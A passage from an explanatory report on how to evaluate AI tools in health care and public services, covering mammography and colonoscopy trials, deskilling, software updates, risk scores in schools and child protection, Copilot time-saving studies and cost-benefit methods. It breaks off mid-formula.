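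Choosing the margin is a value judgement. Among 53,000 women, 20% more interval cancers would be about 19 extra cases, and the programme would save about 48,000 readings in return. A region where women wait months because it cannot find breast radiologists might accept a risk that a region with plenty of them would refuse.

### Were the extra cancers dangerous?

The trial's sensitivity figures look more decisive. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a significant difference. These percentages are the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

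Two radiologists: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

With AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

The figure can rise because screening misses fewer cancers, or because it finds more cancers that would not have appeared within two years. In MASAI, screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so roughly the same number in each should have had cancer. That leaves about 65 extra cases to explain.

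Some of these cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening or later, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman, who then has surgery or radiotherapy for no benefit. A doctor cannot tell which kind a particular tumour is.

The types of cancer give some clues. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, argues that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit. But a harmless cancer would tend to look the same as a dangerous one caught early. Radiologists also found more in situ cancers with AI (68 compared with 45 without it). These cancers have not yet invaded the surrounding tissue and are a common source of overdiagnosis. About half of the increase was high-grade disease and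 none was in the lowest grade, which is reassuring. But in situ interval cancers did not become rarer (seven with AI, four without), so there is no sign that the extra in situ cancers would have surfaced within two years.

Lång told Healio's *Q&A* (2025) that it is important to see whether advanced cancers become rarer in the next screening round. That comparison would still be informative if every woman had AI-supported screening next time, but comparing total cancers would not, because AI would also find harmless cancers in the women who had standard reading before. The gap of 65 would shrink whether or not the extra cancers were dangerous. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University, so researchers may lose the chance to compare totals.

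Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three analyses had deaths or overdiagnosis as an endpoint. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez adds that the researchers studied one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and did not evaluate cost-effectiveness. The case for adopting the AI to reduce workload depends less on these unknowns than a claim that it saves lives.

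### How far an early measure can be trusted

Interval cancers are a surrogate outcome for deaths, and a better one than the number of cancers found, because overdiagnosis cannot reduce the number of interval cancers. A surrogate is most reliable when trials have shown that treatments that change it also change the final outcome by a predictable amount, and less reliable when the only evidence is that the two are correlated.

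In a colonoscopy, for example, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop or die from bowel cancer later. AI software that marks possible growths on the screen raises the rate. In a review of 44 randomised trials cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without.

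A higher detection rate does not show that the software prevents cancer. A doctor may have a high rate because she examines the bowel slowly and thoroughly, which also helps her find the dangerous growths, whereas the software can raise the rate by pointing out tiny ones. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, notes that much of the extra detection involves very small adenomas, that doctors using AI also remove more harmless polyps, and that no randomised trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on the software in 2025 because it considered the evidence on long-term outcomes too uncertain.

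### Extending the results with a model

When a decision cannot wait for the final outcome, assessors use a decision model to extrapolate the results beyond the end of the study. For MASAI, a modeller would sort the women's cancers by type and stage, take the chance of dying at each stage from cancer registries, and project outcomes for both groups to the end of their lives. Measuring survival from diagnosis would mislead her. If a woman dies in 2035 whether doctors find her cancer in 2028 or 2030, the earlier diagnosis raises her survival from five years to seven without lengthening her life.

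The modeller also has to assume how many of the 65 extra cancers are overdiagnosed. Suppose early treatment of a dangerous cancer gains one QALY, and needless treatment of a harmless one loses half a QALY.

| Share overdiagnosed | Gained | Lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52 | 6.5 | 45.5 QALYs |
| 50% | 32.5 | 16.25 | 16.25 QALYs |
| 67% | 21.7 | 21.7 | 0 |

The values are invented, but the example shows why a model cannot replace the missing follow-up. The result depends on a number the trial did not measure, and a modeller could defend 20% about as well as 50%.

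### Discounting

Assessors also give less weight to costs and benefits that come later. In the UK the usual rate is 3.5% a year for both, so the present value of something that happens in *t* years is:

Present value = amount / 1.035^t

A QALY gained in ten years counts as 0.71 of a QALY today, one gained in 20 years as 0.50, and one gained in 30 years as 0.36.

Suppose a health service spends £200,000 now on screening software that prevents one woman's death in ten years' time, and she then lives for ten more years in full health. Without discounting, the software costs £20,000 per QALY. With discounting, her ten extra years (years 11 to 20) count as 5.9 QALYs, and the cost rises to £33,900 per QALY. If the same money prevented a death on a hospital ward this year, and that patient also lived for ten more years in full health, the discounted gain would be 8.3 QALYs, at £24,000 each. The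 delay alone can therefore move a product from below NICE's new threshold range to near the top of it.

One objection to discounting benefits is that a year of life in 2046 will be worth as much to the person living it as a year now is to anybody else. But if assessors discounted only the costs, any programme would look better value the longer the service delayed it, so there would never be a good time to start. Discounting also shrinks late harms, though this gets less attention. If a tool damages a service 15 years from now, the damage counts for only 60% of its size.

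### Do doctors lose skills they no longer practise?

Loss of skill, or deskilling, is the late harm that people most often predict from AI. If software always points out adenomas, doctors may get worse at finding them without it. Budzyń and colleagues published the first direct evidence of this in 2025, from four Polish centres that had started using AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The same 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 previous colonoscopies, performed all of them.

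The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so any loss seems to have affected mainly less dangerous adenomas.

Zhou raises several objections. The study was not randomised, and it is unclear whether chance decided which patients were examined without AI after the software arrived. If not, easier or healthier patients may have ended up in that group. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. Three months is also a short time, and the season changed. However, one difference between the groups works against these doubts, because the later group had more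 men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest in a letter on the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, that doctors may be reallocating their skill, for instance by spending less effort on spotting growths and more on seeing every part of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals do not preserve the abilities that doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. Budzyń and colleagues replied that they meant their work to generate hypotheses, and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

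They also noted that if doctors who use AI become worse at working without it, the control groups in earlier AI trials may have had worse results for that reason. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before a trial, and in 28% with AI and 22% without it during the trial. The trial would show a six-point gain from AI, although the detection rate with AI was no higher than it had been before the hospital bought it.

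### Studies that found no loss

Two later studies found no decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Share of examinations with such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
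|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while using AI, but their later results, adjusted for differences between patients, were no better or worse than before they used it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). This interval excludes the Polish estimate of 0.69 but does not rule out a smaller loss.

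The Norwegian measure is a surrogate for the adenoma detection rate, which is in turn a surrogate for cancer. It leaves out the smallest growths, which make up most of the extra growths found with AI and which a doctor might stop noticing. Several of the less experienced doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last period.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) studied a Japanese hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but notes that it comes from a single hospital and that the research team included developers of the software.

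On this evidence, a loss of skill within a few months or years is possible but unproven, and the Polish figure probably overstates any loss. None of these doctors learned the procedure with AI from the start. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five trials, names the unaided skill of doctors who did as the priority for future research.

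### An effect that faded in Kentucky

A tool's effect can also disappear as staff drift back to their old habits. The best-known example predates the current generation of AI. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law that required judges to consider a risk score, calculated from a simple checklist, when setting bail. The law professor Megan Stevenson examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges substantially changed how they set bail at first, but the number of people released rose only a little. The changes then eroded as judges returned to their old habits. The extra releases also led to more missed court dates and more offences committed before trial.

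An evaluation of only the first months would have found a large change in judges' decisions, and an economist might have multiplied that change by the number of years the state expected to use the score. Suppose a tool frees 1,000 hours of staff time in its first year and the saving shrinks by a quarter each year. Over five years it frees about 3,050 hours, whereas multiplying the first year's saving by five gives 5,000. Judges could depart from the score, as clinicians usually can with AI, so evaluators should record how often staff follow a tool's advice for as long as the service uses it.

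### Software that outruns its evidence

In MASAI, radiologists used version 1.7 of a product called Transpara. Version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, a year before the researchers published their count of interval cancers. Hill and colleagues call this problem evidence decay, meaning that sound evidence loses relevance as the product changes.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the software on 117,709 old mammograms from Norway. The software scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 indicates a high risk of cancer.

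| Examinations that scored 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers that radiologists had found (737) | 642 | 689 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 90 | 89 |
| Healthy women whom radiologists had recalled (3,071) | 774 | 963 |

The new version is better at flagging the cancers that radiologists had found. It is no better with interval cancers, of which 23 gained a score of 10 and 24 lost it. If a programme gave a second reader only to images with the top score, the update would take that reader away from 24 women with a cancer that screening had missed. In the last row, version 2.1 also agrees more often with the radiologists' false alarms. It might therefore encourage them to recall more healthy women, but researchers cannot find that out from old images.

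### Planning for updates

The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, in which they state the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one and what standard the product must still meet. For example, a supplier of screening software could promise to test every new version on archived mammograms. The new version would have to give the top score to at least as many known cancers as the old one, and to no more than 11% of all examinations. Version 2.1 would pass on the cancers that radiologists had found and on the 11% limit, but fail on interval cancers by a single case. A sensible plan would therefore allow some tolerance, which the assessors should set before anyone sees the results, as the MASAI researchers did with their margin.

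If NICE ties its guidance to a particular version, as Hill and colleagues recommend, somebody has to decide which updates should prompt a review. They cite experts who warn that suppliers may update quietly to avoid a review if the rules are too strict, and that loose rules let through changes that affect patients. They suggest that some assessments should cover the update process itself, including whom the supplier must tell and whether a hospital can go back to the earlier version.

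Hill and colleagues also recommend that conditional approval come with explicit criteria for stopping. Such approval works best when the missing evidence comes quickly. NICE set a two-year period for AI that finds fractures, which may be long enough to learn how many fractures staff miss. Two years is too short to count interval cancers, because the last women to join need two years of follow-up after joining, and far too short to count deaths.

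Stopping may also be impractical by then. A screening programme that needs 44% fewer readings may not replace the radiologists who retire. If poor results emerged after five years, the programme could switch off the software but would no longer have enough radiologists to read every mammogram twice. A credible stopping rule would have to include a plan for keeping enough radiologists or recruiting them quickly.

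### Can monitoring replace trials?

One alternative to long trials is to monitor the tool continuously while staff use it. Monitoring is good at catching a tool that performs badly when it soon becomes clear whether its outputs were right. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anybody evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Clinicians had not noticed because they see alerts one patient at a time. The hospitals could have found the problem without a comparison group by checking their own records to see which patients turned out to have sepsis. Chan and colleagues found that Epic's score was much more accurate in New York, so each hospital would have needed to check for itself.

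Monitoring is much weaker for rare and late outcomes. A programme that screens 50,000 women a year would expect about 88 interval cancers at the rate in MASAI's control group, and chance alone could produce from about 70 to 106. If the software raised the true rate by 20%, the expected number would be 106, at the top of that range, so the programme would miss the increase about half the time in any one year. It would also have to wait two years for the figures.

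Monitoring also cannot show what would have happened without the AI, so a rise in detection after a hospital installs it might come from a new training course. Loss of skill is even harder to see, because doctors' results with AI could remain excellent while their unaided ability declined.

Routine records are much more useful when a health service has a comparison group, which a staged rollout provides for a while. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration. The study compared 42 randomly selected facilities that had AI devices with 97 that did not, and detection rose with AI at every level of doctor skill. This design combined the scale of routine data with most of a trial's protection against bias.

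When every site has the tool, a hospital can still create a comparison by switching it off on some days. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, either in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. To detect a fall in unaided detection from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 810 examinations without AI in each of two periods. If AI raises detection by eight percentage points, as in the review of 44 trials, about 65 of those 810 patients would go home with an adenoma, usually a small one, that the software would have found. Simulation would avoid these misses, but doctors may look more carefully when they know they are being tested.

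## Do these methods work outside health care?

Health technology assessment relies on a common measure of benefit, a body with the power to decide, routine data on outcomes and a workforce trained to analyse them. Schools, welfare offices, courts and councils usually lack at least one of these. A hospital that suspects its doctors are losing skill can count the adenomas they find, and an assessor can estimate the QALYs lost when they miss some. But a head teacher who suspects that an AI tool is making staff worse at noticing struggling pupils has no agreed unit for measuring the harm and no assessor to ask.

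### What is missing, and where

Courts have plenty of data. Stevenson's study of bail in Kentucky covered more than a million cases. But releasing a defendant before trial benefits the defendant and may harm someone else, and there is no agreed unit for comparing the harm of a month in jail with the harm of a burglary.

Schools have exam results and researchers who know how to run trials. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds trials in English schools, converts the results into months of extra progress. A head teacher can use these figures to compare tutoring with a reading scheme, but not with a school nurse or a new roof. Welfare offices and councils often have less data on outcomes. They know how many claims they decided and how quickly, but they rarely track what happens to the people they refused.

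The power to decide is the rarest of the four. When NICE recommends a medicine in a technology appraisal, the NHS normally has to fund it. English schools mostly choose their own software, and a council can buy an AI tool that a neighbouring council has just abandoned. Local choice lets a school drop a bad tool without waiting for national guidance, but each school has to find and judge the evidence for itself.

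### Substitutes for the QALY

Cost-benefit analysis converts every cost and benefit into money. Suppose an AI tutor costs £400,000 and helps ten more pupils finish school, each of whom earns an extra £60,000 over a lifetime (after discounting). The net benefit is £200,000, which a government can compare with the net benefit of a road. However, measuring benefits in money tends to favour richer people. If an analyst values waiting time at the wage of the person waiting, a tool that saves an hour each for 1,000 people on £40 an hour is worth £40,000. The same tool is worth £12,000 if the 1,000 people earn £12 an hour, so this method would usually favour a passport office over a benefits office. Analysts can use one average value for everybody or give extra weight to gains for poorer people, but somebody has to choose that weight.

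Wellbeing measures are based on how people rate their own lives. The usual unit is the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, which is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. UK Treasury guidance from 2021 values it at about £13,000 in 2019 prices. Suppose a quicker decision spares a claimant five weeks of worry that would have lowered her life satisfaction by half a point. The gain is 0.5 × 5/52 = 0.048 of a WELLBY, or £625. A calculation that counted only her time would miss this gain. But young children cannot rate their life satisfaction reliably, and the question is too general to detect a small benefit such as a clearer letter.

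Multi-criteria scoring doesn't require converting every effect into a single unit. A panel scores each option on several criteria, gives each criterion a weight and adds up the weighted scores. For example, a council might score tool A at 90 for speed and 40 for fairness, and tool B at 60 for speed and 70 for fairness.

| Weights | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% speed, 40% fairness | 70 | 64 |
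| 40% speed, 60% fairness | 60 | 66 |

The panel at least has to state its weights, so residents can object to them. But the method leaves out opportunity cost. The council cannot tell from a score of 70 whether the tool is worth £200,000, or whether the money would do more good if spent on home care.

### An accurate warning system in Wisconsin's schools

Graduation is about as clear an outcome as a school system can offer. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) uses it to evaluate the state's Dropout Early Warning System, which began in 2012. The system uses more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 5 to 8, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate the chance that the pupil will graduate on time. It then labels the risk low, moderate or high. School counsellors mainly use the labels to decide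 which new ninth-graders to help first.

The predictions were good, with an AUC of 0.80. Among about 215,000 students, 97% of those labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk. The scores understated nearly every student's chance of graduating on time, but this matters little to a counsellor who only needs to know whom to see first.

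To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. In effect, a student with a predicted 75.4% chance of graduating was labelled high-risk, and a student with a 75.6% chance was labelled moderate-risk. These students are practically identical, so if the one labelled high-risk is more likely to graduate, the label is probably the reason.

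| Change of label | Students near the cut-off | Effect on graduation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1) |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points (−2.0 to 11.6) |

Neither effect is statistically significant, but the labels may still have been useful. A gain of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. The second comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true effect was nearly ten points or more. Even a decade of data from a whole state was too little, because the comparison can use only students close to the cut-off.

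The design also cannot measure the system's overall effect, because counsellors may make time for students with the high-risk label by spending less with those just above the cut-off. In the French counselling trial, counselled job seekers similarly took jobs that others would have got. The data did not show which help a label led to, because each school chose its own response, such as tutoring or counselling.

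Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. Within a given school, a student's test scores, race and gender added little to predictions of the risk of dropping out, because Wisconsin's schools are so segregated by income and race. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that choosing students by school and district alone would have raised graduation by at least as much as the scores did. Perdomo told the technology news organisation The Markup (2023) that such a system would also be "much more actionable", presumably because a state can send money or training to a school.

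Their argument depends on the assumption that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If intensive support mainly benefits the few students at greatest risk, a state would still need to identify them individually. The researchers also warn against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City.

Other evidence suggests that the response to a warning matters more than the warning. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states to adopt an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly, but suspensions and low grades had not. By contrast, Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advisers followed a protocol that used student data, and the graduation rate rose by seven percentage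 points.

### A risk score in child protection

In a Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They can visit about 30% of the families. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether a team could see a risk score for the family it was discussing. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children.

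The score ran from 1 to 20 and reflected the chance that the authorities would place the child in foster care within two years. That chance was below 0.5% for a score of 1 and 48% for a score of 20. The model used only past records, so the score did not reflect the new allegation, which the team knew about. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they had it.

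Grimon and Mills randomised households, and a child who came to the agency's attention again stayed in the same group, which kept the groups separate over time. An earlier trial elsewhere had randomised by team and day, so families who returned could move into the group with the tool.

The agency's own figures were poor outcome measures, because a rise in foster placements could mean that staff were finding more children in danger or that they were removing children needlessly. Grimon and Mills instead obtained statewide hospital records and counted the kinds of visits that doctors associate with maltreatment.

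| Hospital visits per child | Without the score | Change with the score | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six measures fell, but none of the declines was significant at the 5% level. An index combining them fell by 0.05 standard deviations (P = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children the county placed in foster care than for other children. The researchers preregistered the six measures but not the method of combining them, and a simple count of the relevant visits gave P = 0.10. The result is encouraging but needs to be confirmed by a second trial.

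Having the score changed which families the teams chose among those with similar scores, but not the number of investigations or the share of high-scoring children they visited. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6% when it did not. This may be because, according to meeting notes, teams with the score more often discussed who had custody and what had recently changed in the family, perhaps because they no longer had to piece together its history.

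Grimon and Mills also checked whether the tool shifted help away from families without a score, by comparing days when many families had scores with days when few did. Children without scores did no worse on days when many families had them, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out some shift.

The researchers had no QALYs to work with, so they calculated the marginal value of public funds:

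Marginal value of public funds = what the benefit is worth to the people who receive it / net cost to the government

The tool kept an estimated 20 children out of the worst 1% of outcomes. Each maltreated child costs the public at least $62,500 in special education, criminal justice and health care, so the estimated saving was $1.25 million, compared with about $280,000 to build and run the tool for two years. Because the tool saved more than it cost, its net cost was below zero, and by convention its value is treated as infinite.

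An infinite value is little help in choosing between two tools that both have one, and this one is sensitive to its inputs. The researchers note that the result holds even if the government saves only a quarter of the $62,500 per child, or $312,500 in total. But the margin of error on the 20 children runs from about six to 35. If the number is six and the government saves a quarter of the $62,500 for each, it recovers less than $100,000. The calculation also assumes that every child who left the worst 1% was spared maltreatment.

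### Twenty-six minutes a day

A general office assistant such as Microsoft 365 Copilot is harder to evaluate than a risk score, which leads to a specific outcome. The assistant's effects are as diffuse as those of an AI scribe, and there are no patient outcomes to measure.

The UK government gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations from October to December 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. A minister described the methodology as "robust" in a statement published by UK Parliament (2025).

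The figure for time saved with Copilot comes from a survey that 7,115 people answered. Each chose a band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour", and the analysts averaged the midpoints. The survey had no option for losing time, but this alone makes little difference. If the 17% who noticed no clear saving had lost ten minutes a day, the average would fall by only about two minutes. Missing answers could matter more. If the other 12,885 staff saved ten minutes each, the average for all 20,000 would be about 16 minutes. The largest doubt is whether people can judge their own savings, since doctors' impressions of the time that scribes saved them had no relation to their logged time. The Government Digital Service advises readers to consider other research on the value of self-reported savings.

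Two of the 12 organisations published evaluations of their own.

| Evaluation | Staff with Copilot | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service, June 2025 | 20,000 | None | 26 minutes saved a day |
| Department for Business and Trade, August 2025 | 1,000 | Interviews with six colleagues | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions, January 2026 | 3,549 | Survey of 2,535 colleagues | 19 minutes saved a day |

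The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) used a more careful measure. Staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts counted time as lost if staff spent it on something they would not otherwise have done, such as making an image, or on output they then discarded. By this measure, most kinds of task still showed a small saving, with the largest in writing, but scheduling meetings and making images took longer.

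The evaluators found no evidence that the saved time had raised productivity, and colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who had it. This null result is weak because only 32% of users returned a diary and six colleagues are too few to notice much. The evaluators did not assess value for money.

The department came close to running a much better study. It gave about 700 licences to volunteers and the other 300 or so to a random sample of staff. If it had also tracked a second random sample without licences, it would have had a randomised trial like the one researchers ran with Copilot at 66 large firms.

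The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compared survey responses from staff with and without licences, adjusting for job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. It acknowledges that licence holders were volunteers or nominees, that nobody measured their work before the trial, and that every outcome was self-reported. Frontline staff in Jobcentres did not receive Copilot, so the trial could not show whether claimants got a better service.

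The difference between 19 minutes and 26 matters less than it may seem. If a licence costs £240 a year and an hour of a civil servant's time costs £24, the licence pays for itself by freeing ten useful hours a year, or less than three minutes per working day. It is harder to tell whether the freed time is useful. An evaluator could measure how many letters a team answers, how long people wait for a reply and how many decisions staff have to correct.

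### The Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism

In May 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published a briefing on such evidence. Imogen Parker, one of its associate directors, summarises it in *Measuring up* (Parker, 2026). She writes that researchers measure time or cost savings but not whether services improve, seldom count what a technology costs over its lifetime, and follow few pilots after they end. Positive figures get the headlines, and AI companies shape much of the research. Parker also criticises surveys that ask people to estimate the time they save without letting them answer that a task took longer. She names no study, but the description fits the cross-government survey.

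Government estimates of possible savings and productivity benefits run as high as £45 billion a year. *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) describes a briefing that warns that "single studies can become powerfully relied on" when AI spreads faster than the evidence. The briefing asks researchers to report ranges, use several methods, and measure service quality, error rates and fairness as well as time.

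Parker's best example concerns social workers who use AI to transcribe their meetings. The social workers hoped to spend the saved time with families, but some managers implied that they might raise caseloads instead. Either use of the time could count as a productivity gain, but if heavier caseloads drive social workers out of the profession, the gain could reverse after the evaluation has ended.

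Markson's article carries no government reply. Parker does welcome official investment in new methods and in a new AI Economics Institute. Statisticians had already begun related work. The UK Statistics Authority's *National Statistician’s Independent Review of the Measurement of Public Services Productivity* describes a project with the Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute to develop a way to choose and evaluate uses of generative AI, including how much productivity they add. The later Work and Pensions evaluation also shows that departments can improve their methods, since its analysts noted that the two earlier studies had no formal comparison group and included one in their own.

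### Which methods transferred

Study designs transferred most easily outside health care. Researchers randomised households in Colorado, schools in the Midwest and job markets in France, and none of these trials needed a QALY. Programme theory did not need to be transferred, because evaluators of social programmes have their own version. Liu and colleagues describe the "program logic model", a diagram linking an organisation's staff and money to its activities, and those activities to short-term and long-term outcomes.

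Evaluations outside health care also need a comparator. In a welfare office, this is often a set of rules rather than current treatment, the usual comparator in health care. Liu and colleagues, borrowing a term from Johnson and Zhang, call these rules the "bureaucratic counterfactual". Housing agencies, for example, give priority to certain categories of applicant, based on a mix of health needs, local ties and ideas about who deserves help. An evaluator who compares a risk score with random allocation will overstate its value. The score should have to outperform simple alternatives such as Wisconsin's school-level targeting.

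The limits that health researchers found also appeared outside health care. Liu and colleagues mention a large trial in which caseworkers could see which job programme would probably suit each client best, but largely ignored the advice. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) describes two tools in a national school system that worked technically but had not moved beyond limited use. One estimates children's body measurements from photographs so that schools can refer those who may need help. Extending data collection to more schools took over six extra months of negotiation, and wider use still depends on having somewhere to refer the children.

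Health care's unit of benefit, threshold and deciding body did not transfer. The Colorado researchers had to measure their outcome with hospital records, which worked because maltreatment injures children. The effects of a tool that helps people appeal a parking fine or find a school place would not appear in those records. Without a threshold, nobody could say whether the 19 minutes Copilot saved were worth more than another use of the money.

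### Where a ratio is the wrong test

Patients can usually refuse a treatment, but families cannot refuse a child protection investigation and defendants cannot refuse a bail hearing. Public bodies that use this kind of power owe people more than a good average result. Rystrøm and colleagues list what AI can put at risk, including open decision rules, reasons the affected person can understand and contest, equal treatment, and an official who answers for the outcome.

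Suppose an AI tool stops fraudulent benefit claims worth £3 million a year but wrongly cuts off 100 people, each of whom loses half a WELLBY. At £13,000 per WELLBY, the harm is £650,000 and the net benefit is £2.35 million. The arithmetic is correct, but subtracting one from the other treats taxpayers' gains as making up for the losses of people who were entitled to their money. Anyone whose payment stops is owed reasons and a chance to appeal whatever the net benefit, though an economist should still count the cost of providing them.

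In child protection, the law already limits what an algorithm can decide. Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm alone decided, partly because state law requires a visit after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child's score is 1. The law also forbids visits based on a high score when the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. They simulated the algorithm-only group instead, using assumptions that favoured the algorithm. The algorithm still did no better than social workers who had the score, and it would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children.

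Evaluators can measure equal treatment. In the Colorado control group, teams investigated Black children far more often than other children with similar scores, and the gap was narrower when teams could see the scores. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the change is very uncertain. The tool also seemed to narrow gaps in harm between groups of children, but the effect was not statistically significant. An earlier draft reported it as highly significant because of an error in a statistical command.

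In Wisconsin, an average over all students would have hidden a difference between racial groups. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, white students had scores of about 0.35 and others about 0.6. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first, although both groups needed help equally. The label can also do harm that graduation rates don't measure. In The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), a former student said that calling children high risk means "you're not even giving them a chance". Reviewers of the second tool that Legara and colleagues describe, which listens to children read aloud, required limits on who could see the risk scores and rules against stigmatising labels before any wider use.

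A tool can put people's rights at risk even when it makes no decisions. In October 2023 New York City launched the MyCity chatbot to answer questions from business owners. The following March, local reporters found answers stating that landlords could refuse tenants who pay with housing vouchers and that employers could take a share of workers' tips, both of which are illegal in the city. If a landlord had turned away a tenant on this advice, she would have suffered a spillover from a chatbot she had never used, and she would have had no official decision to appeal. A city lawyer with a list of questions about local law could have found these errors in an afternoon, without a trial.

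## How much can be learned before deployment?

Some effects exist only once people use a tool. New York, for example, could not have learned from a list of questions how many landlords would act on the MyCity chatbot's wrong answers. Evaluators can still learn a good deal in advance. They can work out whether a tool could ever be worth its price, simulate the queue it will join, run it on live cases without showing anyone the results, and try it in a few places first. Each method relies on assumptions, which are easier to see in a hypothetical example.

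### An invented council assistant

Suppose a council receives 100,000 enquiries a year about housing, council tax and benefits. Staff spend 12 minutes on each, and their time costs £30 an hour. A supplier offers an AI assistant that finds the resident's records and drafts an answer, which cuts the time to 8 minutes. The assistant costs £150,000 a year.

Time saved: 100,000 × 4 minutes = 6,667 hours

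Value of that time: 6,667 × £30 = £200,000

Surplus: £200,000 − £150,000 = £50,000

Now suppose residents find the council easier to deal with and contact it more often. Each extra enquiry takes eight minutes of staff time, which costs £4. If enquiries rise by 12.5%, the extra 12,500 cost £50,000 and the surplus disappears.

The council can read the price in the contract and time its staff, but testing the assistant's answers cannot show how much enquiries will grow, because this induced demand depends on what residents do.

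### Ruling a tool out on paper

Early health technology assessment (early HTA) estimates a product's value during development. According to *Applying early health technology assessment (e-HTA) to inform investment*, its broad aim is to advise developers, manufacturers and investors on a product's likely safety, effectiveness and cost-effectiveness.

The simplest version is headroom analysis, which asks how much a product could cost and still be worth buying if it worked as well as anyone could hope:

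Headroom = λ × largest plausible health gain + largest plausible saving

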